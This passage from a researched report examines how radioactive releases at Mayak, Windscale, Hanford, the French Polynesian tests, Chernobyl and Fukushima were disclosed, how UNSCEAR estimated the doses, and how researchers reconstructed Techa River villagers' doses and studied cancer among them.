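The figure of 2,500 man-sievert for the explosion is less than half the total that Standring and colleagues cite, which is 1,300 for the people who left and 4,500 for those who stayed. The evacuees are unlikely to explain the difference, because the two sources disagree by only about 500 on how many there were. If the 1993 total included the same 1,300 man-sievert for them, it left:

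2,500 − 1,300 = 1,200 man-sievert

That is an average of 5 mSv each for the about 260,000 people who stayed, compared with 17 mSv in the later account. Averages for a population with low doses can easily differ this much, because assessors have to decide how many years to count, how far out to draw the edge of the trace, and how much local food people ate. Strontium-90 decays slowly, so a calculation that stops after thirty years omits some of the dose. The averages therefore probably differ because the two calculations had different boundaries, not because someone discovered a larger release.

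The estimate of the release itself hardly changed after the Soviet government first gave one. In June 1989 it had reported about 2 million curies:

2 × 10^6 curies × 3.7 × 10^10 Bq per curie = 7.4 × 10^16 Bq, or 74 PBq

UNSCEAR's figure of 74 PBq is the Soviet figure converted to other units, and outside evidence supports it only loosely. Strontium-90 made up a little under 3 per cent of the cloud, or about 2 PBq, and the contaminated area that Trabalka and colleagues described implies at least 0.9 PBq. Their work would have shown that a very low official figure was wrong, but it could not have distinguished 74 PBq from 50 or 150 PBq.

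UNSCEAR's 2008 report to the Assembly mentioned only briefly that weapons plants had exposed local populations. The accompanying table of average doses has lines for medical scans, bomb tests, Chernobyl and civil nuclear power, but none for the military plants. The table gives worldwide averages, which the exposures from Mayak barely affect. The 2000 annex remained in print, so the omission did not make the information secret again.

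### Four hours of natural radiation

In Gonzalez, in *Global levels of radiation exposure*, a summary of the 1993 report by a senior IAEA official, doses appear as equivalent periods of natural exposure. All the atmospheric weapons tests together, counting doses that people have yet to receive, equal 2.3 years of it. The average person receives 2.4 mSv a year from natural sources, and there were then about 5.4 billion people, so the tests come to:

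2.3 × 0.0024 Sv × 5.4 × 10^9 ≈ 30 million man-sievert

The Techa adds very little to that:

6,200 ÷ 30,000,000 ≈ 0.0002, or 0.02 per cent

With the higher estimate for the 1957 explosion, the two releases total 12,000 man-sievert, still only 0.04 per cent of the dose from military uses. The world's population receives 6,200 man-sievert from natural sources in a little over four hours. Gonzalez put the dose from military uses at 2.3 years of natural exposure, leaving out the production of weapons material. Including Mayak would not have raised that figure to 2.4 years. The uncertainty in the estimate for the tests is far larger than the entire dose on the Techa.

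UNSCEAR's earlier global totals were therefore sound even though the Soviet Union had concealed Mayak from the committee. The omission mattered because the dose was concentrated among few people. The Techa villagers received an average of roughly 30 mSv a year, more than 250 times the 0.11 mSv that the average person received from weapons-test fallout in 1963, when fallout doses peaked.

Chernobyl is a closer comparison. UNSCEAR estimates that more than 300,000 recovery workers there received an average of nearly 150 mSv in 1986. The average on the Techa was higher, at over 200 mSv in total, although it built up over a longer time. Unlike the Chernobyl workers, who were sent to a known disaster, the Techa villagers, including small children, did not know they were in one.

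UNSCEAR's reports from before 1993 gave an accurate estimate of how much radiation humanity had received from military activities, but they did not mention these villages. Gonzalez acknowledges that individual exposures differ widely, but adds that UNSCEAR is mainly concerned with the global picture. A committee with that priority can get its main estimate right without the data that matter most to the people worst affected, and it cannot tell from the estimate's accuracy that anything is missing.

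### The dispute over Chernobyl's health records

The historian Kate Brown has argued that something similar happened with illness after Chernobyl. For *Manual for Survival* (2019), Brown read Soviet health ministry files and other papers in archives in Ukraine, Belarus and Russia. Local doctors had reported more anaemia, thyroid disease, infections and complicated pregnancies in contaminated districts. Brown charges that Soviet officials classified this evidence and that international agencies then ignored or dismissed it, partly because governments that had tested nuclear weapons feared claims for compensation.

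The evidence that officials withheld information is strong. In June 1986 a department of the Soviet health ministry ordered its staff to classify treatment results and the radiation doses of people who had worked at the reactor. In 1992 the journalist Alla Yaroshinskaya published secret minutes of the Soviet leadership, which recorded 10,198 people in hospital on 12 May 1986, 345 of them with signs of radiation sickness. The public had heard of a few hundred patients at most. Brown counted about 40,000 hospital admissions that summer.

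These numbers contradict the official medical findings less directly than they seem to. UNSCEAR counts 134 plant staff and emergency workers with acute radiation syndrome, of whom 28 died of it. Doctors admitted many other people for observation because they lived nearby and nobody yet knew what dose they had received. The admission records are good evidence of how large the emergency was and how much the government concealed, but they do not show that the people admitted had radiation injuries.

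The local doctors were right about thyroid cancer. Brown writes that Ukrainian doctors had given the International Chernobyl Project tissue samples from children with the disease, and criticises the project for giving them so little weight. In September 1992 Vasily Kazakov and colleagues reported in Nature that Belarus had recorded two childhood cases in 1986, six in 1989, 29 in 1990 and 55 in 1991. Several foreign specialists doubted that radiation could cause cancer so soon, and thought doctors were finding more tumours because they were looking harder. The increase continued, and in 2011 the United Nations Information Service reported more than 6,000 cases, 15 of them fatal, among people exposed as children or adolescents. UNSCEAR attributes a substantial portion of the cases to iodine-131 in milk.

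Radiation scientists have rejected Brown's wider claim. Jim Smith, an environmental scientist who has worked around Chernobyl for decades, reviewed the book in the Journal of Radiological Protection and objected that it left out much of the published research and blamed radiation for illnesses at doses too low to explain them. Epidemiologists also object more generally to records of this kind. A district's disease count can rise because of radiation, but also because doctors examined people more often, frightened people went to the clinic, or health was worsening across the collapsing Soviet Union. Separating these causes requires data on individual doses and a comparison group examined just as closely, and most of the Soviet files have neither.

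More examinations can produce an apparent epidemic. Bodanski describes a study of cancer around Three Mile Island, the American power station that had a serious accident in 1979 but released little radioactivity. Diagnoses near the plant rose in 1982 and 1983 and then fell back, while cancer deaths did not rise, as one would expect if worried residents had gone for more check-ups. Around Chernobyl, people also had a financial motive to register as victims. According to a UN report that Bodanski quotes, their benefits came to depend on it, which encouraged an "exaggerated awareness of ill-health".

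Brown replies that the standard risk estimates come mainly from Hiroshima and Nagasaki, where survivors received a single burst of radiation from outside the body, and may not fit people who ate contaminated food for years. This is a fair point, and the Techa villagers matter to the argument because their exposure was also slow and partly internal. But it shows only that the risk might be higher than the standard estimate, not that radiation caused the illnesses in the files.

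The official wording is also easy to misread. Apart from thyroid cancer, UNSCEAR found "no consistent evidence" of radiation-related illness in the general population. It did not say that nobody else had been harmed. Bodanski gives about 30,000 possible cancer deaths from Chernobyl on the assumption that risk is proportional to dose all the way down. At the usual risk of 0.05 deaths per sievert, that corresponds to:

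30,000 ÷ 0.05 = 600,000 man-sievert

Most of this was in small doses to a large number of people. About one person in six dies of cancer anyway, so even 30,000 extra deaths over several decades would not show up in the statistics. Elisabeth Cardis and colleagues estimated in 2006 that Chernobyl would cause about 16,000 cancer deaths in Europe by 2065, and they also thought national cancer figures were unlikely to reveal them. Brown's critics could therefore be right that the archives do not prove a hidden epidemic, even if the true death toll is far above the few dozen deaths that doctors have identified individually.

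The committee's procedure gives some support to Brown's complaint about what the experts read. Official contact points from Belarus, Russia and Ukraine attended the July 2008 session at which UNSCEAR approved its latest study of Chernobyl's health effects, which it published almost three years later (UNSCEAR 2011). Much of the committee's access to local data therefore still depended on governments, and clinic files that a ministry had never analysed were unlikely to reach it this way. Researchers could test Brown's claim by matching the district records with the doses since estimated for each village and checking whether illness rose with dose among people whom doctors had examined equally often.

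## Late or partial disclosure by Britain, the United States, France and Japan

Britain, the United States and France also kept records of radioactive releases secret for decades, although they had a free press and independent courts. Japan disclosed far more, and much sooner, after the Fukushima accident in 2011. UNSCEAR depended on all four governments for data, so their cases help show how much of the disclosure problem at Mayak was specific to the Soviet Union.

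### The Windscale fire

On 10 October 1957, eleven days after the tank exploded at Mayak, workers at Windscale in north-west England found a fire in a reactor that made plutonium for British bombs. The government could not hide the accident, because it had to stop farmers across some 500 km² from selling milk contaminated with iodine-131. According to UNSCEAR's *Exposures to the public from man-made sources of radiation*, the prompt ban reduced the doses from iodine.

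The government did hold back the full explanation of the accident. Sir William Penney, who ran Britain's atomic weapons laboratory, led an inquiry that reported within weeks. A journal later reprinted its findings as *Report on the accident at Windscale No. 1 Pile* (2017). Three of the five men on the inquiry worked for the Atomic Energy Authority, which owned the reactor, but they still criticised its instruments and organisation. The prime minister, Harold Macmillan, published only a shortened account in November 1957. According to Surf Wiki, a copy of Wikipedia, he feared that the accident would damage nuclear relations with the United States. The full report became public in January 1988.

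The fire also released polonium-210, which the reactor was making for the triggers of early bombs. Polonium is harmful mainly when inhaled or swallowed. Staff of the Atomic Energy Authority published the release almost at once, though critics later accused the government of concealing it. In a parliamentary answer (Hansard, 1988), a minister listed two papers from 1958 that mentioned the polonium, one in Nature and one for a UN conference. British scientists had also found it on air filters from several places in Europe. *Measurements of the radioactivity of the cloud from the accident at Windscale* describes how they gave the results to an international research programme.

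Even so, Britain's National Radiological Protection Board left polonium out of its 1982 dose assessment. It added the polonium a year later, after the researcher John Urquhart drew attention to it in New Scientist, and its estimate of eventual cancer deaths rose from about 20 to just over 30. The measurements had been in print for 25 years, but no official assessor had used them to calculate a dose.

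The Windscale reactors belonged to the military fuel cycle, which UNSCEAR did not cover until 1993. UNSCEAR's 2000 annex lists polonium among the main substances released and gives a collective dose of 2,000 man-sievert, close to the 2,500 the committee gave in 1993 for the explosion at Mayak. But the Windscale dose was spread over a large population, and nobody had to leave home.

The biggest revision of the source term came in 2007, when John Garland and Richard Wakeford combined old measurements with a reconstruction of the weather. They raised the estimate for iodine-131 from 740 to 1,800 terabecquerels (TBq, thousandths of a petabecquerel), for polonium from about 9 to 42 TBq, and for caesium-137 from 22 to 180 TBq. Physics Today's *Windscale radiation leak twice as dangerous than previously thought* (2007) reports that the fire may have caused several dozen more cancers than earlier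 estimates suggested. Dose estimates changed less than the source term because assessors had based them largely on contamination measured in milk, air and soil. The revision came nineteen years after the Penney report became public and did not rely on newly released secrets.

### Hanford and the Green Run

Hanford, in Washington State, made the plutonium for the Nagasaki bomb. From December 1944, reprocessing there released iodine-131 from the chimneys, and it reached people mainly through milk. According to the National Academies' *Hanford Site History*, iodine-131 accounted for over 90 per cent of the dose people received from the plant.

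The public learned almost nothing about these releases for four decades. On 27 February 1986, the Department of Energy made 19,000 pages public, a stack six feet high according to the Arms Control Association's *The Destructive Legacy of Plutonium Reprocessing*. The *HTDS Guide* from the CDC, the US public health agency, attributes the disclosure to public concern and Freedom of Information Act requests. The department had long argued about it internally, according to *Nagasaki bomb was the opening act of Hanford's nuclear mission* in The Spokesman-Review, a local newspaper. The newspaper had to go to court for some of the most sensitive files.

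Its reporters added up the figures in the documents and found that Hanford had released nearly a million curies of iodine between 1944 and 1957. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island had released 15 to 24 curies. The government-funded Hanford Environmental Dose Reconstruction Project later estimated a somewhat lower total, about 740,000 curies (27 PBq) of iodine-131, which is fifteen times the revised figure for the Windscale fire. About 685,000 curies escaped in the first years, according to the project's *Iodine-131 Releases from the Hanford Site, 1944 through 1947*.

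The documents also revealed a deliberate release. On the night of 2 December 1949, Hanford's operators dissolved fuel that had cooled for only 16 days instead of the usual 90, with the chimney filters turned off. Nuclear Monitor's *New documents reveal story behind green run* (1992) puts the iodine-131 released at 11,000 curies. With iodine-131's half-life of 8.04 days, the shorter cooling time had a large effect:

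(90 − 16) ÷ 8.04 ≈ 9.2 half-lives, and 2^9.2 ≈ 590

The fuel therefore held roughly 590 times as much iodine-131 as it would have after normal cooling. The experiment was called the Green Run because fuel that has barely cooled is known as "green". It was the largest single release of iodine-131 in Hanford's history, and the National Park Service's *The Green Run* reports that it reached vegetation as far away as southern Oregon. But it made up only 1.5 per cent of Hanford's total iodine-131 releases, so the routine releases of the 1940s contributed far more to most people's doses.

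In 1989, The Washington Post still described the reasons for the experiment as unknown. *Nuclear Health and Safety* (1993), a report by Congress's auditors at GAO, explained them. The Soviet Union had tested its first bomb in August 1949, and the US Air Force wanted to know whether aircraft could detect a distant plutonium plant by sampling its gases. So the United States had secretly contaminated its own territory to practise finding plants like Mayak. GAO found that the release had exceeded Hanford's own limits. It also described twelve other releases at three sites between 1948 and 1952. In two tests at Los Alamos, radiation reached small towns 70 miles away.

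UNSCEAR's 1988 report left out weapons plants two years after the Hanford documents came out, so secrecy cannot fully explain the omission. The 2000 annex lists American releases and local doses, and adds that studies then under way might extend them.

People who had lived downwind of Hanford sued DuPont and General Electric, which had run the site. According to Archives West's description of its *Roy Haber Hanford Nuclear Reservation Downwinders Case Collection, 1942-1997*, the companies denied that anyone could prove which cancers the iodine had caused, but did not contest the size of the releases. The total of 740,000 curies came from negotiation and extrapolation, according to the same description. A separate study of 3,440 people who had been children near Hanford found that thyroid disease did not increase with estimated dose. The records made this study possible, but individual doses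 remained uncertain, which makes a small effect hard to detect.

### The French tests in Polynesia

France exploded 41 nuclear devices in the air over two Pacific atolls between 1966 and 1974. UNSCEAR took its account of the local doses from French scientists. Its 2000 annex reports that five tests directly exposed people in the region, that the most exposed received 1 to 5 mSv in the following year, and that the collective dose was 70 man-sievert.

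At least one figure in the annex should have been questioned. The annex gives Tahiti's population in 1974 as 184,000, but later estimates put the population of all of French Polynesia at about 120,000. It is unclear whether the error affected the estimate of the collective dose.

France's atomic energy commission, the CEA, which had helped develop the bombs, published its own dose calculations for six tests in 2006. These went beyond what UNSCEAR had reported. For a small child on the Gambier Islands, the CEA estimated a dose of between 3 and 10 mSv from the first test alone. At France's request, the IAEA had foreign experts review the calculations and published the result as *Rapport sur l'examen par des experts internationaux de l'exposition du public*. The reviewers assumed that the French data and calculations were correct, so their review could not have found a wrongly copied measurement.

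The French government declassified monitoring records from the tests in 2013, after legal action by victims' groups. In *Radiation Exposures and Compensation of Victims of French Atmospheric Nuclear Tests* (2022), Philippe, Schoenberger and Ahmed compared more than 200 documents with the CEA's work. Their most important case was Centaure, a test of 17 July 1974. Its cloud rose to 5,200 m instead of the expected 8,500 m, and the wind carried it to Tahiti, where it arrived two days later in heavy rain.

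For the area around Papeete, where about 80,000 people lived, Philippe and colleagues changed three of the CEA's inputs:

- At Mahina, Tahiti's main monitoring station, the CEA had counted only the fallout of 19 July, 2.5 million Bq per square metre. The records gave a total of 3.4 million, or 1.36 times as much.
- The CEA had assumed that Papeete received 0.13 times as much as Mahina. The original map of 1974 showed up to 0.3, and ground away from the roads could have had 30 per cent more, which makes 0.39, three times the CEA's ratio.
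- There were no measurements of vegetables from Papeete's market that July. The CEA had used values from the least contaminated market on the island, and Philippe and colleagues used those from the most contaminated place.

The first two changes together raise the dose from inhaled material and from radiation outside the body by a factor of:

1.36 × 3 ≈ 4.1

With an allowance for measurement error, the upper limit on the dose to an adult in Papeete rose from 0.45 to 1.24 mSv. Across all six tests, Philippe and colleagues found that the CEA's highest estimates could be 2 to 10 times too low.

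The difference matters for compensation under French law. People with certain cancers who had been in Polynesia during the tests could claim compensation unless the state showed they could not have received 1 mSv in any year. On the new figures, about 110,000 people might have reached that threshold, ten times as many as on the old figures.

The CEA responded in 2022 with a booklet on the tests, in which it maintained that contamination had been limited and that France had not hidden information from Polynesians. Journalists reported in 2025 that the CEA had sent thousands of copies to the islands. A deputy in the Assemblée nationale accused the CEA of campaigning to discredit the findings. In 2025 the CEA's director of military applications testified under oath to an Assemblée nationale inquiry.

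France's radiation safety institute had meanwhile made its own estimate for Centaure in spring 2021. The full report, *Évaluation de l'exposition radiologique des populations tahitiennes aux retombées atmosphériques* (2025), came out only after the parliamentary inquiry heard of the work in May 2024. By the time it was published, the institute had become part of a new regulator, ASNR, which issued the report. The table compares the three estimates for Papeete.

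| | CEA, 2006 | Philippe and colleagues, 2022 | ASNR, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of estimate | Single value | Upper limit | Average |
| Fallout on the ground, million Bq per m² | 0.33 | Up to 1.3 | 0.73 |
| Dose to an adult, mSv | 0.45 | 1.24 | 0.6 |
| Dose to a child aged 1–2, mSv | 1.19 | 2.34 | 1.5 |

ASNR correctly concluded that all the estimates were of the same order of magnitude, but the legal threshold of 1 mSv falls between them. ASNR's own inputs support part of the criticism. For 19 and 20 July it used 3.36 million Bq per square metre at Mahina, almost exactly Philippe and colleagues' figure, and its value for the ground in Papeete is more than twice the CEA's. Its lower dose estimates don't refute the upper limit, because it deliberately estimated averages and left out the most unfavourable cases. A claims committee that must rule out a dose of 1 mSv needs to know about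 those cases.

ASNR also found that contaminated food, mainly vegetables and milk, gave small children most of their dose in almost every place it studied. In its annex, UNSCEAR had attributed the exposures mostly to radiation from the ground, reasoning that Tahitians drank little local milk, but it had not mentioned vegetables.

UNSCEAR's collective dose holds up better. With ASNR's average for adults in Papeete, and about 2 mSv for the 7,500 people elsewhere on Tahiti, Centaure alone comes to:

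80,000 × 0.0006 Sv + 7,500 × 0.002 Sv ≈ 63 man-sievert

Including children's higher doses and the other islands would add to this, but the total would probably be no more than a few times UNSCEAR's 70. As with Mayak, the committee's broad total was more reliable than its account of the people who received the highest doses.

Opening more files cannot fill every gap. Schoenberger's *Radiological Risk Imposition as Environmental Violence* reports just over 30 monitoring stations for 118 inhabited islands and atolls, so on most islands nobody took the measurements that a claimant would now need.

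French legislators eventually voted to compensate nuclear test victims without requiring a minimum radiation dose. The Sénat's *Indemnisation des victimes des essais nucléaires menés entre 1960 et 1996* (2026) reports that only 3 per cent of claims succeeded between 2010 and 2017, and that the state had paid 108 million euros on 1,538 claims by 2025. According to LCP's *Indemnisation des victimes d'essais nucléaires* (2026), parliament gave final approval on 1 December 2026 to a bill that the government had tried to change substantially. Libnanews' *Essais nucléaires français* (2026) reports that the bill abolishes the dose threshold and reopens rejected claims. Boursorama's *Essais nucléaires français en Algérie et en Polynésie* (2026) puts the possible cost at 2.3 billion euros over 10 to 20 years.

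If the threshold is abolished, most of the money will go to people whose cancers had other causes, which is the argument against abolishing it. Philippe and colleagues estimate that the 110,000 people developed about 10,000 cancers of the recognised types between 1975 and 2020, around a hundred times as many as the fallout would be expected to cause. But no test can identify which cancers the fallout caused, and the state created that uncertainty by exposing people without measuring their doses.

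### Fukushima

The accident at the Fukushima Daiichi power station in March 2011 was public from the first day, but some important information came late. The government's computer system, SPEEDI, forecast where the radioactive cloud would go, but officials released the first results on 23 March and most of the rest in May. In the meantime, some people from the town of Namie fled to a district in the cloud's path. The operator, TEPCO, took two months to confirm that reactor cores had melted. In 2016 it admitted that its president had told staff not to use the word "meltdown".

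UNSCEAR announced in May 2013 that it expected no immediate health risks and considered long-term ones unlikely. IPS's *U.N. Downplays Health Effects of Nuclear Radiation* quotes the physician Helen Caldicott, who called this ridiculous and said that many people had suffered acute radiation illness, with nosebleeds and hair loss. The estimated public doses were far too low to cause such illness. Caldicott also said that a 1959 agreement gave the IAEA oversight of the World Health Organization's research on nuclear accidents, but UNSCEAR is not a party to that agreement.

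Physicians' groups made a better argument in 2014, after UNSCEAR published its full report. They objected that the report relied on food data collected by Japanese authorities, TEPCO's dose records for workers, and a release estimate by Japan's state nuclear research agency. That estimate put the caesium-137 release at 8.8 PBq, while a team led by Andreas Stohl, using measurements from Japan and abroad, had estimated about 37 PBq.

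UNSCEAR recalculated the internal doses of a sample of workers and confirmed TEPCO's figures where the company had detected iodine-131 in the body. It could not confirm the figures for many other workers, because TEPCO had measured those workers too late. For most of the public, the committee started from measurements of contamination on the ground, which American aircraft had also surveyed. The size of the release therefore mattered less than critics assumed, especially as the wind blew most of it out over the Pacific. Their objection is stronger for evacuees, because UNSCEAR had to use the estimated release (the source term) and a weather model to estimate what they had breathed in before they left.

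The committee revised its estimates in its 2020/2021 report, using research published up to the end of 2019. It compared its models with more measurements of people and adopted more realistic assumptions about diet, time spent indoors, and how much iodine the thyroid absorbs in a population that eats a lot of seaweed. Its highest estimate of the average thyroid dose for evacuated infants fell from about 80 to 30 milligrays (for this kind of radiation, one milligray to an organ equals one millisievert). The first report had therefore overestimated the doses, which is hard to reconcile with the charge that dependence on official data had led the committee to understate them.

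In March 2011, after the Fukushima accident, Japanese officials measured radiation in the thyroids of only about 1,080 children. The iodine-131 decayed within a few months, so nobody can now measure the other children's doses directly. UNSCEAR can still refine its models to estimate them.

### How long each government took

| Event | Information released late | Year of release | Delay | What led to it |
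|---|---|---|---|---|
| Techa dumping, from 1949 | Figures for the releases | By 1991 | About 42 years | Political opening after Chernobyl |
| Mayak explosion, 1957 | The accident itself | 1989 | 32 years | Looser censorship and local protest |
| Windscale fire, 1957 | The full inquiry report | 1988 | 30 years | Routine opening of old government papers |
| Hanford releases, from 1944 | Plant records | 1986 | About 41 years | Information requests and public concern |
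| Green Run, 1949 | The experiment itself | 1986 | 36 years | The same release of documents |
| Centaure test, 1974 | Monitoring records | 2013 | 39 years | Legal action by victims' groups |
| Fukushima, 2011 | Forecasts of the cloud's path | 2011 | Up to two months | Pressure from the press and public |

The American government took about as long to disclose Hanford's early releases as the Soviet government took to disclose the contamination of the Techa River, so long secrecy was not unique to the Soviet Union. All the delays of thirty years or more involved weapons programmes. Fukushima was a civil power station, which may explain Japan's faster disclosure as much as its political system does. By then, cheap radiation detectors and the internet were also available, which may have contributed.

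Democratic institutions helped most once people knew what to ask for. The US Freedom of Information Act had been in force since 1967, but Hanford's neighbours got the main documents only in 1986. Britain had no such law until 2000, so the Penney report stayed closed for the standard thirty years. French courts could order the release of files, but only after victims' groups had organised and sued. French Polynesia's elected assembly waited 39 years after the first test for the right to hold an inquiry, according to its report *Les polynésiens et les essais nucléaires*.

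Disclosure also had consequences sooner where people could act on it. In the year the Hanford documents came out, American reporters added up the site's releases, and within three years safety concerns had closed nearly every major US weapons plant. By contrast, some villagers were still living beside the contaminated Techa River in 2004.

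## Dose reconstruction and health studies along the Techa

The records released after 1989 showed how much waste had gone into the Techa, but not how much radiation each villager had received. Russian and American researchers have since estimated individual doses with a set of computer programs called the Techa River Dosimetry System, and have used the estimates to study cancer among the villagers. They could do this because the state had measured the contamination even while hiding it. PNNL, an American government laboratory that took part, notes that the authorities collected and stored data on the villagers for more than fifty years.

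### Working back from the strontium in bone

Soviet surveyors took only isolated readings on the Techa in 1950 and 1951, when nearly all the waste went into the river, so calculating doses from the release works poorly there. *Retrospective dosimetry of the emergency exposed population of the Urals region* (Shishkina, Tolstykh and colleagues, 2024) describes how researchers instead start from the radioactive material in people's bodies and the radiation measured where they lived. They calculate doses from the plant's releases only where they have nothing better.

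Most of these measurements come from the Urals Research Center for Radiation Medicine in Chelyabinsk. Between 1951 and 1989 it collected results from bone, tooth and excreta samples for more than 10,000 people. From 1959 its staff held a radiation detector against the teeth of about 12,000 people, and from 1974 they measured strontium-90 in the bodies of 21,200 people with a purpose-built whole-body counter. The center's archive also has results for 10,500 samples of river water and 12,500 of milk.

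Strontium-90 is a good starting point because it stays in bone for decades, so a reading from the 1970s still shows roughly how much a person swallowed in 1950. Shishkina, Napier and colleagues (2023), in *Dose estimates and their uncertainties for use in epidemiological studies*, set out the calculation, which multiplies five quantities for each person and year:

intake = reference intake × village ratio × age ratio × personal factor × ratio to strontium-90

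- The reference intake is the amount of strontium-90 that an average adult swallowed that year in one of two villages. For Muslyumovo, 78 km from the original discharge point, the researchers combined measurements of teeth, water and milk. Teeth take up most of their strontium while they are forming, so people born in different years carry traces of different years' intake. For Metlino, 7 km from the discharge point, the researchers also had measurements of excreta. Its intake was short, because the authorities banned the use of river water there in August 1951.
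- The village ratio adjusts this amount for the other villages. It comes from the strontium in the bodies of people who lived in one place from 1950 until at least 1953, when 95 per cent of the intake took place. It depends mainly on whether the village drank from the river or from wells.
- The age ratio allows for how much water and milk children drank.
- The personal factor compares a person's own strontium reading with the village average. About 6,500 people have a usable reading, and another 8,500 take the average of those they lived with.
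- The last ratio converts strontium-90 into each of the other substances in the water, such as caesium-137 and ruthenium-106. Most of these decayed or left the body long ago, so here the researchers do need the source term. They combine it with a river model that estimates how much of each substance remained in the water at each village.

Caesium needed an extra step because it also reached people through milk. For the first 48 km, the flood plain was too waterlogged for villagers to use for fodder. Farther downstream they used it extensively, and milk became their main source of caesium.

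A model of the human body then turns the intake into a yearly dose to each organ, measured in grays (Gy), which here are numerically equal to sieverts. The marrow received more than the stomach because strontium in bone irradiates it for life. The average internal dose to people exposed on the Techa was 294 milligrays (mGy) to the marrow and 31 mGy to the stomach.

### Radiation from the riverbank

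The contaminated mud also irradiated people from outside. The formula for a year's external dose is:

dose = A × D × [T1 + R × (T2 + H × T3)]

D is the annual dose in air at the river's edge, and A converts it into an organ dose. T1, T2 and T3 are the shares of the year that a person spent on the bank, outdoors elsewhere and indoors. R is the ratio of radiation near the house to radiation on the bank, and H is the ratio of radiation inside the house to radiation outside it.

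Suppose a villager spent 5 per cent of the year on the bank, 25 per cent outdoors elsewhere and 70 per cent indoors, with R at 0.03 and H at 0.5. The part in square brackets is then:

0.05 + 0.03 × (0.25 + 0.5 × 0.70) = 0.068

Almost three-quarters of this person's external dose comes from the 5 per cent of their time spent on the riverbank. The result therefore depends heavily on T1, the time on the bank, which the researchers took from old surveys of how villagers spent their days. In *Key results of the Techa River Dose Reconstruction, and Possible Future Endeavors*, Napier and Smith (2024) concede that earlier versions of the dose reconstruction misjudged how much this time varied and that the current version still needs correcting.

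Residence histories link each person to these quantities. The programs account for moves between villages, and a register of 14,300 households gives each house's distance from the river. For the East Urals Radioactive Trace, the calculation starts with the strontium-90 on the ground in each of 83 settlements and uses measurements of local food. It does not adjust for measurements of individual residents.

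### Checks with teeth, blood cells and bricks

Researchers cannot fully check the internal doses against strontium readings, because they already used those readings to calculate the doses. Three other methods are more independent.

The first uses tooth enamel, where radiation knocks electrons loose and some remain trapped for decades. A technique called electron paramagnetic resonance counts these trapped electrons, which gives the total dose to the tooth. The teeth of people living along the Techa contained strontium-90, so the researchers had to measure it and subtract its contribution to find the dose from outside the body.

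Chromosomes provide a second check. Radiation can make them exchange pieces, and fluorescent dyes reveal the exchanges in white blood cells. The number of exchanges reflects both the external dose and the dose to the marrow. Bricks store some of the energy they absorb from radiation and give it off as light when heated, so bricks from old buildings near Metlino provided the third check.

Shishkina, Napier and colleagues report that the calculated doses agree well with those from teeth and blood cells. The European Union also funded such comparisons, according to CORDIS's *Final Report Summary*. But enamel results exist for only 220 people. Both enamel and bricks also test the external dose, whereas about 84 per cent of the average marrow dose was internal. Napier and Smith think the evidence supports the doses overall, but they report an unresolved discrepancy. Measurements of people born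 after 1953 suggest that the system may underestimate what residents swallowed in later years.

### What changed between versions

The 2000 version of the dose reconstruction used average doses for each village and age group, adjusted for where people had lived and when. It placed everyone in a village at one representative location. Ostroumova, Preston and colleagues (2008) listed the planned corrections in *Breast cancer incidence following low-dose rate environmental exposure*. These would use better information from Mayak on the timing and composition of the releases, the position of each house, each person's source of drinking water, and more whole-body readings. They would also include other exposures, such as those from the 1957 explosion.

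The new information changed the source term. Ostroumova and colleagues gave a total of about 100 PBq, of which 20.4 per cent, or roughly 20 PBq, was strontium-89 and strontium-90. The 2024 figures from Chelyabinsk are 115 PBq in total and 16 PBq of strontium, or 14 per cent. Tolstykh, Shishkina and Sharagin, in *Retrospective Dosimetry in the Southern Urals*, cite a 2012 re-evaluation of the 1949–1951 releases as one basis for the newer doses. A change in the source term affects the strontium doses, which rest on measurements of people, less than it affects the doses from short-lived substances and from radiation on the banks in 1950 and 1951.

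Average and median doses in the 2009 version were consistently higher than in the 2000 version. The 2016 version added more detail about individuals by dividing nine villages on the upper river into 47 areas according to their exposure, and by adjusting the internal dose where a person or their household has a strontium reading. The highest estimated stomach dose was 470 mGy among the women Ostroumova and colleagues studied with the 2000 doses, and 980 mGy in the larger group covered by the 2016 version. The average for people on the river is still about 40 mGy, so the revisions seem to have changed the estimates for the most exposed people more than for the typical villager.

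### 1,500 dose histories for each person

The 2016 system can also estimate the uncertainty in its doses. It repeats the calculation 1,500 times for each of 48,036 people, with different plausible inputs each time. Each repetition gives a year-by-year dose history for 23 organs, covering up to 67 years.

The program first draws values for 1,436 quantities that affect many people at once, such as a village's average intake of strontium. It then varies 422 more separately for each person, such as time spent on the riverbank. The distinction matters because individual errors, such as those that arise when one woman drank less river water than her neighbours, tend to cancel out across people. But if the researchers have overestimated a whole village's intake, everyone's dose there is too high, and adding more villagers to the study does not correct it.

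Shishkina and colleagues give two examples with almost the same average marrow dose from internal exposure. A man born in 1926, who lived 50 km downstream, had his strontium measured 19 times between 1976 and 1989. A woman born in 1948, who lived 30 km downstream, was never measured. The spread of such doses is a multiplying factor, the geometric standard deviation, which is about 2 for the man and about 4 for the woman. About 90 per cent of the simulated doses should lie within that factor raised to the power 1.645, above or below the central value:

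man: 0.89 Gy, multiplied or divided by 2^1.645 ≈ 3.1, or about 0.3 to 2.8 Gy

woman: 0.56 Gy, multiplied or divided by 4^1.645 ≈ 9.8, or about 0.06 to 5.5 Gy

Her range is approximate because her simulated doses do not fit this statistical pattern well. Even so, the researchers can hardly tell whether her marrow received a small dose or a very large one.

The simulations cover only the errors that Shishkina and colleagues thought to include, and they acknowledge that they may have missed important sources of uncertainty. For most inputs, they also had to judge the likely size of the error themselves.

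### Cancer in the cohorts

A cohort study follows a fixed group of people for years and records who falls ill or dies. The main Techa cohort consists of nearly 30,000 people born before 1950 who lived by the river at some time between 1950 and 1960. Researchers mostly compare members who received high doses with those who received low doses, adjusting for age, sex and ethnic group. They report an excess relative risk (ERR), the proportional rise in the disease rate per gray (Gy). An ERR of 0.6 per gray means the rate is 60 per cent higher after 1 Gy, or 6 per cent higher after 100 mGy.

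*Protracted Radiation Exposure and Cancer Mortality in the Extended Techa River Cohort* (Krestinina, Preston and colleagues, 2005) used the dose estimates from 2000 and found that deaths from solid cancers (those that form tumours in organs) and from leukaemia rose with dose. Two later studies used the dose estimates from 2009. *Solid Cancer Mortality in the Techa River Cohort (1950-2007)* counted deaths, and *Solid Cancer Incidence in the Techa River Incidence Cohort* (Davis, Krestinina and colleagues, 2015) counted new cases between 1956 and 2007.

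The largest analysis of solid cancer, *Mortality and Cancer Incidence in the Techa River and 1957 Accident Cohorts* (Preston 2024), combines people exposed along the river with people exposed on the trace left by the 1957 accident. It covers 47,950 people followed for a total of 1.39 million person-years, with an average dose of 37 mGy. *Lung cancer mortality risk in the South Urals Population Exposed to Radiation* (Mikryukova 2025), published in July 2025, uses a still larger cohort, which adds people born after the releases began and follows deaths from 1950 to 2020.

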